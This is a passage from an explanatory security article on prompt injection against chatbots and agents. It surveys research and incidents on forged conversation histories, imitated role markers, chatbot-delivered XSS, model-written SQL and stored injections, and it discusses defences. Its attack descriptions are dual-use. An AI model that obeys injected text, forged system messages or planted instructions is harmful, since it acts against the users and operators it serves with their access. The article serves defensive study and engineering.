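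The assumption that repeated attempts are independent is doubtful. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% within 200 with added safeguards. With independent attempts, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

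The curves probably flatten because some tasks resist nearly every attack while others are quickly compromised, a difference that an average hides. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders of hard targets but makes matters worse for defenders of easy ones, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to every company with the same model and a similar prompt.

Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2% success rate after 15 attempts on a more general test. In Edelman and colleagues' experiment, the same model treated disguised tool text much like a user's request. These results don't contradict each other, because the attacks and settings differed. The browser result also doesn't establish that the true success rate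 is zero. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks in 129 scenarios one time in twenty.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

| | SQL injection | Script injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What interprets the text | The database's parser | The browser's parsers | The language model |
| Formal grammar | Yes | Yes, with different rules in different parts of a page | No |
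| Same input, same effect | Yes, in the same command and database | Yes, in the same page and browser | Often not: most applications pick tokens partly at random, and small changes in the context matter |
| Complete fix | Parameterised queries, for values | Correct encoding, for plain text | None known inside the model |
| How to test the fix | Check that every command uses it | Check every place where text enters a page | Run many attacks, including new ones aimed at the defence, and estimate a rate |
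| What a success can reach | The data open to the application's account, and sometimes the server | Whatever the victim's logged-in session can do | Whatever data and tools the model has, and the beliefs of anyone who reads its output |

SQL injection and prompt injection have the same cause, which is that the application joins trusted and untrusted text. Web developers could recognise this pattern, so the comparison gave them a reason to take a strange new problem seriously. The NCSC's earlier warning reached some of them through ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, which called prompt injection "not very different" from SQL injection. In the NCSC's example at the time, a bank's assistant reads a malicious payment reference and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

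Comparing prompt injection with SQL injection does harm when developers expect the same fix. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats the NCSC's objection that the comparison leads defenders to wait for an equivalent of the parameterised query, though its team had called the attack "command injection" in its early work. David C fears a wave of breaches like the one that followed careless use of SQL. The incidents recorded so far don't amount to such a wave. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection wouldn't make OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies already work hard to stop it, which is plausible but hard to check.

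*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison with SQL injection also understates the damage prompt injection can do, and that script injection is a closer match. Prompt injection and script injection both run with the application's permissions, and one poisoned page or document can affect everyone whose application retrieves it. The paper understates the harm of SQL injection, which can sometimes reach the server as well as the database. But prompt injection does resemble stored XSS, because both can wait in storage until someone with greater privileges opens the text.

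The comparison fails because Owen's company has no equivalent of encoding to apply at that moment. Encoding works for a shop's reviews because it stops the browser from treating the text as code while the customer can still read it. Owen's assistant has to interpret the meaning of Marta's complaint to summarise it, and an injected instruction works through that same meaning.

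## Forged messages in the conversation history

A conversation history can contain forged messages, which the named speaker never wrote. The complaint that Owen's assistant reads is different because it did come from Marta. If a forged message shows the parcel company's bot promising a refund yesterday, the bot will probably treat the promise as real in its next reply.

Messages can be forged in two ways. Some applications store the history in the customer's browser and accept whatever the browser sends back, including forged messages. Others keep an accurate history, but a message in it contains text that imitates the markers between messages, so the model reads that message as several. Storing the history securely prevents only the first kind of forgery, because the imitated markers arrive inside a message that someone really sent.

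### Why the model accepts the record

The model receives a role label with each message but no evidence that the label is true. The company that runs the model can't check the label either, since developers may have good reasons to supply earlier replies themselves.

*Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) traces part of the problem to training. The assistant messages in training conversations serve as examples of correct and safe replies, so a model learns to build on such messages but not to check whether they are genuine. The paper compares this to software that checks a password at login and then trusts every later request in the session. The comparison fits the application better than the model, because the model has no session records to check messages against, as a website does.

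Models are similarly susceptible to text that resembles their own reasoning, which many of them write out before they reply. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone succeeded 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% on the others. Adding invented reasoning in the model's style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Rewording the invented reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the model cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, although the argument stayed the same.

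### Histories that pass through the browser

Many small businesses add a chatbot to their website by installing a plugin, a ready-made component that connects the site to a commercial model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins. They found the plugins' code on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 archive of the public web, and on 17,474 in April 2025. In a check of 200 of these sites, 125 had a working chatbot.

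Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, stored the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent all or part of it back with each new message. Visitors control what their browsers send, and none of the eight plugins checked whether the history had changed, so anyone with some technical knowledge could rewrite the bot's earlier replies. Seven of the eight also accepted new system messages, which models treat as coming from the developer. The plugins' dashboards didn't show the forgeries, so a shop owner who reviewed the chats would have seen nothing odd.

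Kaya and colleagues tested the flaw on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, by asking each chatbot for its system prompt. They put their contact details in the requests and changed nothing beyond their own chat sessions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a request with a forged assistant message on 55%, and one with a forged system message on 56%. Altogether, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their prompts.

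The researchers then built a simulated shop, using product pages from a water bottle maker, and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote the shop's system prompts to match those they had found on real sites. The attacker had three aims: to extract the system prompt, to make the sales bot write computer code, and to make the shop's notification tool post a link the attacker chose to the whole staff. They ran each combination ten times. The table gives average success rates.

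| Aim | System prompt | Sent as a user message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | Loose | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Extract the system prompt | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Write code | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write code | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write code | Strict, and forbids coding | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
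| Misuse the notification tool | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |

The tool results look odd because the last column covers only OpenAI's models. The other models accept a single system message and return an error if a request adds more. On OpenAI's models alone, with the loose prompt, misuse of the tool rose from 2% when the attack was sent as a user message to 30% when it was sent as a forged system message.

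Kaya and colleagues report that forging messages makes an attack three to eight times as effective. This range is a rough guide, because a strict prompt often reduced the ordinary attack's success rate to zero, so no ratio could be calculated. For a shop owner, it matters more that the strict prompt stopped almost every attack a visitor could type except misuse of the tool, and that forging undid much of this protection. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably too high for current ones. The flaw is in the plugin, so a better model doesn't remove it.

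### Storing the history on the server, or signing it

Web developers faced this problem long before chatbots. Some early online shops kept item prices in a hidden field of the order form, and customers found they could lower them before submitting it. Developers learned to keep such data on the server and give the browser only a long random session identifier, which customers can't use to change the price.

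The same remedy works for chat. The browser sends the new message and an identifier, and the server adds the message to its own copy of the history. The server also assigns the role, so anything a visitor sends becomes a user message, even if the request labels it "system". Kaya and colleagues recommend either this arrangement or storing the conversation with the model provider.

If the browser must hold the history, the server can sign it. The server computes a code from each message and a secret key that never leaves the server, and rejects any message whose code doesn't match. But if each message is signed separately, a visitor could still drop a genuine message, reorder messages or insert a signed one from another conversation. The signature therefore has to cover the whole sequence and the conversation's ID, and the server has to keep a record of which version is the latest.

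Someone who breaks into the server's storage can still alter the history there. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested integrity checks against this and caught all 126 alterations on each model, with no false alarms. The perfect score is unsurprising, because such a check compares the record with a cryptographic fingerprint, regardless of what the altered text means. Like a parameterised query, it works the same way every time, so rewording the forgery doesn't help an attacker. It only works if the key or fingerprint is kept where the intruder can't reach it.

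The plugin makers were slow to adopt any of this. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to all eight in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The most popular plugin moved its histories to the server by December. The second most popular still accepts forged messages but now logs a warning. Its developer said some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, which made a fix "a delicate balance". The makers of the other six had done nothing about the flaw when the study appeared. By April 2025 the seven unfixed plugins were on roughly 5,700 websites, up from about 3,800 the previous August.

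### Reviews inserted as system messages

An application can also mislabel text without any forgery. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could read the shop's own web pages to learn about its products, and they collected customers' reviews along with the product descriptions. Seven put this material into the context as system messages. Only one used the tool role, which models are trained to treat as the least authoritative. A stranger who posted a review on a site using one of those seven plugins could therefore give it the developer's authority without altering a network request.

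To estimate how many online shops exposed their chatbots to outsiders' text, Kaya and colleagues randomly selected 100 shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customers' reviews or comments on their product pages. Without posting anything themselves, the researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about complaints that customers had already made, and 13 answered with details from those complaints. The study therefore put the share of exposed shops at 13%. The true share is probably higher, because some chatbots declined to discuss individual customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions.

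In the simulated shop, a hostile review contained instructions for the bot to search for a rival brand and show the results to a customer who had asked about something else. The attack succeeded in 28–41% of runs when the software appended the review to the system prompt, and in 6–13% when the software correctly labeled the review with the tool role.

Kaya and colleagues built two defences. UGCBuster groups the text on a page by its position in the HTML and asks a language model which groups look like visitors' contributions, so that the shop can exclude them or label them properly. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the visitors' contributions with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. The other defence uses a language model to add rules against hijacking to each tool's instructions, which lowered attack success by 40–75%. Neither of the two plugin makers that heard about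 the review problem had acted on it.

### Text that imitates role markers

An attacker can imitate a message without access to the history by writing text that looks like the end of one message and the start of another, and placing it where an agent will read it, such as on a web page. The application correctly labels the page as a tool result, but the model may mistake part of it for a new request from the user.

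*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) placed the same malicious instructions in tool results with and without markers imitating the model's own template, and counted how often agents carried them out. With the markers, the average success rate across six models rose from 5.18% to 32.05% in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. It rose from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent uses a tool of the attacker's choosing after reading a poisoned result. A whole invented conversation, in which the user and the assistant seemed to agree on the action step by step, raised the InjecAgent figure to 52.33%.

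The results behind these averages vary widely by model. On InjecAgent, the markers raised the attack success rate from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template has weak markers, so copies of them have little influence on the model. Markers from another model's template also worked, especially if the two templates were similar, and some succeeded against commercial models whose templates are secret.

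Newer models are still vulnerable. In a test by Edelman and colleagues, the attacker's request came from the same pool of office tasks as the user's, so a model had little reason to refuse it except its source. Text imitating a user message succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most resistant of six models. The test measures how often a model mistakes the attacker's text for the user's, and the success rate for plainly harmful requests would be lower.

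Formatting the tool's output offers only partial protection. With AgentDojo's default format, the attack failed against Claude Opus 5 but worked against GPT-5.4. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON and escaped the line breaks and quotation marks, injected requests on both models succeeded more than 80% as often as the user's own.

Imitating the markers around a model's reasoning can have a similar effect. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested identical text on three models with and without such markers. The markers more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash, but their effect varied by model.

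### Neutralising the markers

Chat software is supposed to turn typed markers into ordinary text, but for models that anyone can download and run, it often doesn't. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited the tokenizers of 256 such models. A tokenizer is the program that turns text into tokens, and by default every one of them converted a typed marker into the real special token. This is the closest equivalent in a language model to the stray apostrophe in SQL. A company that runs one of these models with default settings may therefore let a customer end their own message and begin a system message.

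The usual advice is to switch on a tokenizer option that treats typed markers as plain text. Yang and colleagues found that 56.6% of the tokenizers remained open to forgery even with this option on. The option covers only tokens that the model's publisher has declared special, and publishers often don't declare the markers for tool calls and reasoning. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same gap for tool markers in configurations that cover 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models.

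Yang and colleagues propose a stricter separation. Their software inserts the template's special tokens directly by number and encodes the messages with a tokenizer that has no text form for those tokens, so nothing a stranger types can produce one, whatever the spelling. None of the 16,415 variants tested did, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at about 89%.

That guarantee covers the tokens but not the model's response to them. Zhan and colleagues gave models identical text in both forms, adjusting for the extra tokens that plain encoding creates. Encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three families of models, but by only 8 on Qwen3-8B, which still responded to the wording of the imitated message. Yang and colleagues found that the benefit depends on whether the prompt already includes some defence, such as the sentence they added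 in some tests telling the model to treat the user's message as data.

| What preceded the injected instruction | Average of five models, no warning | Llama-3.1-8B, with warning | Ministral-3-8B, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 62.5% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Markers as ordinary text | 92.8% | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| Markers as real special tokens | 99.9% | 98.3% | 99.0% |

Without the warning, the real token made little difference because the models followed almost any text formatted like a new message. With the warning, blocking the token prevented about half the attacks on one model and three quarters on the other. But blocking the token raised the average attack success rate from 46.9% to 68.0% when the text imitated a system message and the prompt had no warning.

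Deleting markers from incoming text is a poorer solution. It damages legitimate messages, such as a programmer's question about chat templates, and Chang and colleagues found that models still respond to slightly altered markers that a filter for exact copies would miss. HTML encoding isn't a substitute either, because some models' markers use square brackets, which it leaves unchanged. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines prompts built with Handlebars, a tool for making web pages whose users may assume that its HTML encoding also protects the prompt.

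Training helps mainly against the kind of imitation in the training data. Edelman and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that only sounds like a user. It learned to resist all such text, but imitations of Qwen's own markers still worked every time. The researchers had more success with a detector that uses the true role of each message, which the software always has. The detector estimates from the model's internal activity which role the model has assigned to each passage, and raises an alarm if a passage in a tool result registers as something else. On two models it caught more than 99% of the successful imitations with no false alarms, but it can't detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone.

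### Genuine messages with hostile text

An authenticated history proves who sent each message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is safe. If Marta types a line meant for Owen's assistant, the server stores it under the user role, the signature matches, and the tokenizer finds no markers to neutralise. Web session security has the same limit. A valid session cookie shows that a request came from a logged-in customer, but the customer may still submit a malicious review.

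Giovanny and colleagues ran into this limit when they added filters for injected instructions. The filters blocked every instruction with a recognisable form, but reworded ones took effect in 47.7–49.5% of cases, about as often as with no filter. Older detectors that look for suspicious patterns also flagged 35–50% of harmless sessions.

An attacker with a customer's login can also change the chat history through the application. MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History* describes attackers who use stolen credentials to delete or edit messages to hide what they have done. A chat window often loads its history only when it opens, so a victim who already has it open may not notice the change. A server that signs whatever an authorised user saves will also sign the edited version, so an investigator will need a separate log that keeps the earlier version.

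An application can label every message with the correct role and still lose those labels when it passes the chat to a model. When Owen asks for a summary, the application may paste the whole chat into a single message, where "Customer" and "Bot" are only words at the start of a line. If a customer typed a line break and the word "Bot" on Monday, the text that followed now looks like the bot's reply, much as a line break in a username can forge an entry in a server log. The database still records that the customer wrote it, but Owen's assistant receives only the pasted transcript.

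## Chat transcripts that run as code in a browser or database

When Owen opens a ticket, the transcript goes to his assistant and also to his browser, which can run scripts. A database likewise runs SQL, including SQL that a bot has written to answer a customer's question. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection to get a model to write HTML or a query that the browser or database then executes. Prompt injection has no complete fix, but the execution is a familiar web or database problem that the application can control whatever the model has written.

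### Lenovo's chatbot and the support agent's browser

In July 2025, researchers from the news site Cybernews tested Lena, the customer service chatbot on Lenovo's website. Lena ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. With one message, which began as an ordinary question about a laptop, the researchers got Lena to put HTML in its answer that made a browser send its session cookies to a server they controlled. A session cookie shows a website that a user has already logged in, so anyone who copies it can often use the account without a password. The AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reproduces the Cybernews report.

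Lenovo's server saved Lena's answer in the conversation history without encoding it, so any browser that loaded the conversation ran the HTML as part of Lenovo's own page. When the customer asked for a human, a support agent opened the same conversation. Opening it was enough to make the agent's browser run the HTML inside the agent's session.

This is stored XSS that passes through a model. The dangerous text is easy to miss because it appeared under the bot's name. A developer who encodes everything customers type may leave the bot's replies unencoded because the company's own software produced them.

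Cybernews reports that the attack exposed active session cookies, including the support agent's. It says an attacker might then, for example, have logged in as the agent and read other customers' chats, but it doesn't report that anyone did. The researchers also thought an attacker might be able to run system commands and install a backdoor, but they didn't try. Browsers normally prevent a script in a web page from doing that, so an attacker would have needed another flaw.

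The report names no victim and describes no real attack. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* is an entry in a monitor that labels news stories automatically. Most of its labels class the case as an incident in which harm occurred, but one classes it as a hazard because the labelled article mentions no breach. The hazard label fits the evidence better.

According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious*, the researchers found and reported the flaw on 22 July. Lenovo acknowledged it on 6 August and had mitigated it by 18 August. The company told Cybernews that it had taken "corrective actions" but didn't say what they were.

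### How a flaw in one's own chat reaches other people

A script that runs only in the attacker's own chat is called self-XSS, and security teams tend to dismiss it because attackers already control their own browsers. Lenovo's flaw mattered because the company's support process passed the chat to someone else.

Cybernews described a similar flaw a month later at Yellow.ai, a company that sells chatbots to other businesses. The bot on Yellow.ai's website could be made to write HTML or script, and SC Media's *Yellow.ai chatbot vulnerability puts cookies at risk* describes the same path from there, through a conversation with a human agent. Willing (2025), in *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*, writes that the company fixed the flaw by sanitising the generated code, though it never acknowledged Cybernews's report. The company later told the publication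 that the researchers had attacked an experimental demo widget on its corporate website, and that its production systems have different security settings. Cybernews had said it was unclear whether Yellow.ai's clients were exposed, so the case is evidence only about one widget.

The security firm Quarkslab shows what else has to go wrong when no support agent opens the chat. Its testers were attacking a client's live system with permission, and they published the details using a laboratory copy, an imaginary medical assistant. They got the model to include script in a reply, and the script ran, but only in their own conversation. Three ordinary web flaws turned this into a takeover of the whole platform:

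- The site had no proper content security policy, so the browser ran the script.
- The session cookie lacked the HttpOnly flag, a setting that prevents scripts from reading a cookie.
- Each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked whether the person opening it owned the conversation.

The third flaw let the testers send their conversation to someone else as a link. If an administrator opened the link, the script copied the administrator's cookie, which the testers could use to log in. An ownership check would have kept the script in the testers' own chat. The HttpOnly flag would have stopped the script from reading the cookie, but the script could still have sent requests as the administrator while the page was open. Quarkslab's main recommendation was to validate and encode every response from the model.

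Yellow.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, its rules for outsiders who report flaws, excludes self-XSS, weak content security policies and missing HttpOnly flags, all of which Quarkslab used in its exploit chain. The company presumably excludes them to avoid receiving many trivial reports.

A bank made the same misjudgement in July 2026. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports that the chatbot of the firm's own bank displayed HTML from a conversation without encoding it. The bank first classified this as a flaw that could affect only the user who triggered it, but the chatbot also read documents and transactions, which come from other people. The testers hid text in a PDF invoice, and when the account holder asked the chatbot to add the payee from the invoice, script ran in the account holder's banking session. The script could do whatever the session allowed, and only a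 second login check protected payments.

They also delivered script through the reference text on incoming bank transfers. The National Cyber Security Centre had once imagined an attack on a bank's assistant by the same route. This demonstration was weaker because the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the chatbot. They were wary of sending too many suspicious transfers through a live banking system. One of their test conversations went to a human agent automatically, but they didn't test whether the script would have run there.

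In some chat products, attackers could exploit this flaw without manipulating a model. *CVE-2025-46719* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, concerns Open WebUI, a program for self-hosting a chat service. Script in a saved transcript ran each time someone opened it, and users could share transcripts. An attacker could also get from the browser to the server, because Open WebUI lets administrators add functions written in Python, and a script running in an administrator's session could do the same. Version 0.6.6 fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8349* (2025) describes script in a PDF that a visitor uploads through Tawk Live Chat and other users later open. In INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11952* (2025), the script is in a transcript that the Oct8ne chatbot sends by email. INCIBE rates all three flaws medium severity.

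### Treating model output as untrusted input

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass a model's output to another component without enough validation, sanitisation or encoding. Because a user's prompt can control the output, OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to functions they were not meant to have. The category includes output that goes into a browser, a database command, a system command line, a file path or an email template. OWASP treats a user believing a false summary as a separate problem, overreliance.

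OWASP's rule is to treat the model "as any other user". The parcel company can therefore handle the bot's replies as it already handles text from users, encoding them one way for a web page and another way for an email. Encoding at the point of output is particularly important here because one transcript may go to Owen's browser, Marta's inbox and a search index. Cybernews also recommends sanitising content before storage, but a transcript cleaned for a browser isn't necessarily safe in the other places.

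*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight kinds of web flaw and reaches a similar conclusion. In its analysis, the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an unsafe component rather than creating the vulnerability itself. That component was either unsafe already or became unsafe when a developer decided to trust the model.

Filtering the input is a poor substitute, because a model can write characters that its input didn't contain. A conventional banking page would have been very hard to attack through payment references, which can't contain the angle brackets that HTML tags need, but the bank's model could write the brackets itself. The bank also had filters that blocked some of the testers' attempts, but the testers got round them within minutes.

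Before the bank's fix, only some of the chatbot's replies were encoded, and the testers spent much of their effort getting unencoded ones. The bank acknowledged the report on the afternoon of 15 July and said about two and a half hours later that the problem should now be fixed. When Positive Security tried again, the replies seemed always to be encoded. The change did not require a better model or a list of known attacks.

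Encoding everything is enough if the chat window shows plain text. Most chat windows also show headings, lists and links, which models write in a simple notation called Markdown and the application must convert to HTML. The safe approach is to generate only a short list of approved tags and encode everything else, including any HTML the model wrote directly. Open WebUI's flaw was in how this part of the program displayed certain HTML tags.

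A strict content security policy then limits the damage if the display code has a mistake, because a script in a saved reply lacks the random value that the browser requires to run it. Cybernews recommends that the policy also restrict where images and fonts may come from. A reply can leak data through an image's address without running any script. Staff pages need the policy as much as customers' pages do, arguably more, because Owen's session has more permissions than Marta's.

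Instructions to the model don't provide the same protection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert website whose bot could fetch web addresses, then tried to make it open internal administrative pages that outsiders couldn't reach. With an ordinary system prompt, the direct attacks succeeded at least sometimes on five of seven models, and never on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse any others, every direct attack failed. But an instruction planted in a concert review still worked on Llama 3.3 in all ten trials, compared with six out of ten without the list. The increase may be chance, since there were few trials and they ran one after another in the same conversation. The attack would have failed if the application had checked each address against the list in its own code.

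### When the model writes the query

Many companies want a bot that can answer questions nobody planned for, such as which depot had the most late parcels in March. To build one, the developer gives the model a description of the database and lets it write the SQL for each question.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) were the first to study what an attacker could do with such a bot. They built a job-advertising website with LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software. For each question, the model wrote a query, LangChain ran it and the model turned the results into an answer. The bot's database account could read and change every table. With LangChain's default prompt, a visitor who knew no SQL could ask in plain English to change another user's phone number, and the model would write the command.

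The researchers then added rules to the prompt that forbade changes to the data or access to other users' records, and found ways around both. They also planted text in a job advertisement. When another user asked the bot about jobs, the model read the advertisement and changed a third person's email address in the database. The researchers ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5. Every attack worked every time, except for one that worked in only 60% of runs on a more elaborate version of the bot. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the seven models, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the email attack on it.

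These models are now old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques on newer ones, though they did not try to improve the attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more determined attempt and had more success. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, they tested agents that analyse company databases, using 25 attacks of a type they call query injection. On the open-source agent DB-GPT, the attacks had some unauthorised effect 48% of the time with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24% with DeepSeek-V3.2. In tests of two commercial services in May 2026, 24% of the attacks affected Google's BigQuery agent and none affected Databricks' agent. These are not rates of data theft, because an effect confined to a single answer also counted as a success.

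A parameterised query can't solve this, because it protects a command whose structure the programmer has already fixed. Here the model writes the structure after reading Marta's message, and the database parses whatever arrives. If the model writes a query for every customer's address, the result is valid SQL, with no stray apostrophe and nothing that a placeholder could contain. In terms of Su and Wassermann's parse trees, the untrusted input is now the entire tree rather than a value at its tip.

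Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that parameterised queries, also called prepared statements, are necessary when the model supplies values but insufficient when it generates the query's structure. Current advice doesn't always make this distinction. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, lists them first among its countermeasures to SQL injection, before read-only execution and output validation.

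### What to use instead

The most direct solution is to take the structure back. The developer writes a fixed set of queries, and the model only chooses one and fills in the values:

```
SELECT status FROM parcels WHERE parcel_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model supplies the parcel number from Marta's message, but the application supplies the customer number from her login, and the model cannot change it. Even if an attacker manipulates the model, this query can return only the status of a parcel that belongs to the logged-in customer.

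Predefined queries make an application less flexible. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues that they require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is hardly a problem for a bot that tracks parcels, but it defeats the purpose of a tool for analysts, who ask new questions every day.

If the model has to write its own SQL, the database can still limit what that SQL does. Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a bookshop website whose bot answered questions about products and reviews.

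| Defence | Typed request to change data | Typed request to read others' data | Planted text that changes data | Planted text that falsifies an answer | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Negligible |
| Rewriting each query to cover only the user's own rows | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | About 2 milliseconds |
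| Loading the user's data into the prompt in advance | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Under 1 millisecond |
| A second model that inspects query results | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | About 0.4 seconds |

Together, a read-only account and rewritten queries stop the first three kinds of attack without relying on a model. The researchers call the second model only a partial mitigation because an attacker may be able to inject instructions into it too.

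They rewrote the queries with their own program because they considered database permissions too coarse, applying only to whole tables. But PostgreSQL, the database they used, can restrict access to individual rows, which is usually safer than maintaining a separate rewriting program. Row-level permissions work only if the database can identify the person asking. Wang and colleagues warn about agents that connect through one shared account with more access than that person has. With such an account, the database can't distinguish Marta's questions from Owen's.

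Telling the model what a user may see does not replace these permissions, even when nobody is attacking. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordinary questions accompanied by the asker's access rules. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest of three sets of databases and 17.8% on the hardest. Hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model reduced the violations, but some models then guessed at the hidden column names. Fei and colleagues want the database to keep enforcing the rules the same way every time. They study the models' compliance because a blocked query leaves the user with an error message instead of an answer.

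The application can also parse each query before running it and reject any that uses a table or operation outside an approved list. A model's SQL has a formal grammar, unlike a prompt, so this check doesn't depend on inferring anyone's intentions. For high-stakes uses, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* adds that people should be able to review and override the query.

Even a permitted, read-only query can do harm. One open-source agent in Wang and colleagues' tests stopped responding for half an hour after it tried to combine two tables of 13.8 million rows each. A time limit on queries would have prevented this. A series of permitted queries may also reveal information that no single query reveals, and checking each query separately won't catch this.

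Permissions also don't protect the model from malicious text in the data it reads. In one of Pedro and colleagues' attacks, a planted advertisement made the bot tell other users that no jobs were available. The bot ran the right query, was permitted to run it, and received the correct rows, but one of those rows contained the attacker's text.

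## Stored text that another person's assistant reads and acts on

Suppose Marta has no missing parcel and wants other customers' addresses. The bot on the website can look up only her own deliveries, but Owen's assistant can look up anyone's, so she puts an instruction for that assistant in her complaint. If the assistant follows the instruction when Owen asks for a summary, it searches the customer records with Owen's permissions.

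NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* described the general form of this attack in 2023. In its example, an application answers questions about people's favourite books from a list that readers fill in themselves. One reader enters an instruction instead of a title, and when someone asks about a different reader's favourite, the application names the book the first reader chose. The attacker needs no unauthorised access, because the form is designed to accept text from readers.

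The attacker in that example can only change an answer. Assistants have since gained tools, and Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Cato that closely resembles the parcel company's case. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions. When an employee handles the ticket using an assistant connected to Atlassian's software, the assistant follows those instructions with the employee's access. It can then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

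### What the attack depends on

| Condition | At the parcel company | What would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Marta can type whatever she likes into the chat | Accepting only fixed choices, such as a parcel number and a type of complaint |
| Storage | The application saves her exact words | Keeping only the fields that staff need |
| Retrieval | Owen's assistant opens the ticket, or a search returns it | Keeping outsiders' text out of the searches that staff assistants run |
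| Obedience | The model takes her sentence as an instruction | Nothing reliably; training, labels and filters lower the rate |
| A usable tool or a way out | The assistant can look up addresses and put them somewhere Marta can see | Removing the tool, asking Owen to approve its use, or blocking the outgoing channel |

The attack needs all five conditions, so the company can stop it by preventing any one of them, though some are much harder to prevent than others. NVIDIA advised developers to sanitise what enters the store, as they would to prevent SQL injection. This is sensible for a list of book titles, since a program can limit the length of each entry, convert it to a fixed format and flag odd entries for a person to check. Complaints are harder to sanitise because they have no fixed format, and an instruction in plain English contains no special character to remove. For loosely structured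 stores, NVIDIA told developers only to consider the risk of letting everyone who had ever had write access "communicate directly with your LLM".

An attacker who puts text in a ticket can easily get it retrieved, because opening tickets is somebody's job. In a search index, the text has to resemble a question that somebody asks. The assistant may follow the injected instructions each time a search returns them, so text that the attacker wrote once may eventually work even on an assistant that rarely follows such instructions.

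Willison (2025) has a shorter list for data theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. It is a good quick test of a product, but it doesn't cover harms that involve no data being sent out, such as the money the company loses when an assistant approves a refund for Marta.

### How a link or an image carries data out

A web address can contain information as well as a location. Search engines, for instance, usually put the search term in the address of the results page. The server that receives a request can log the full address.

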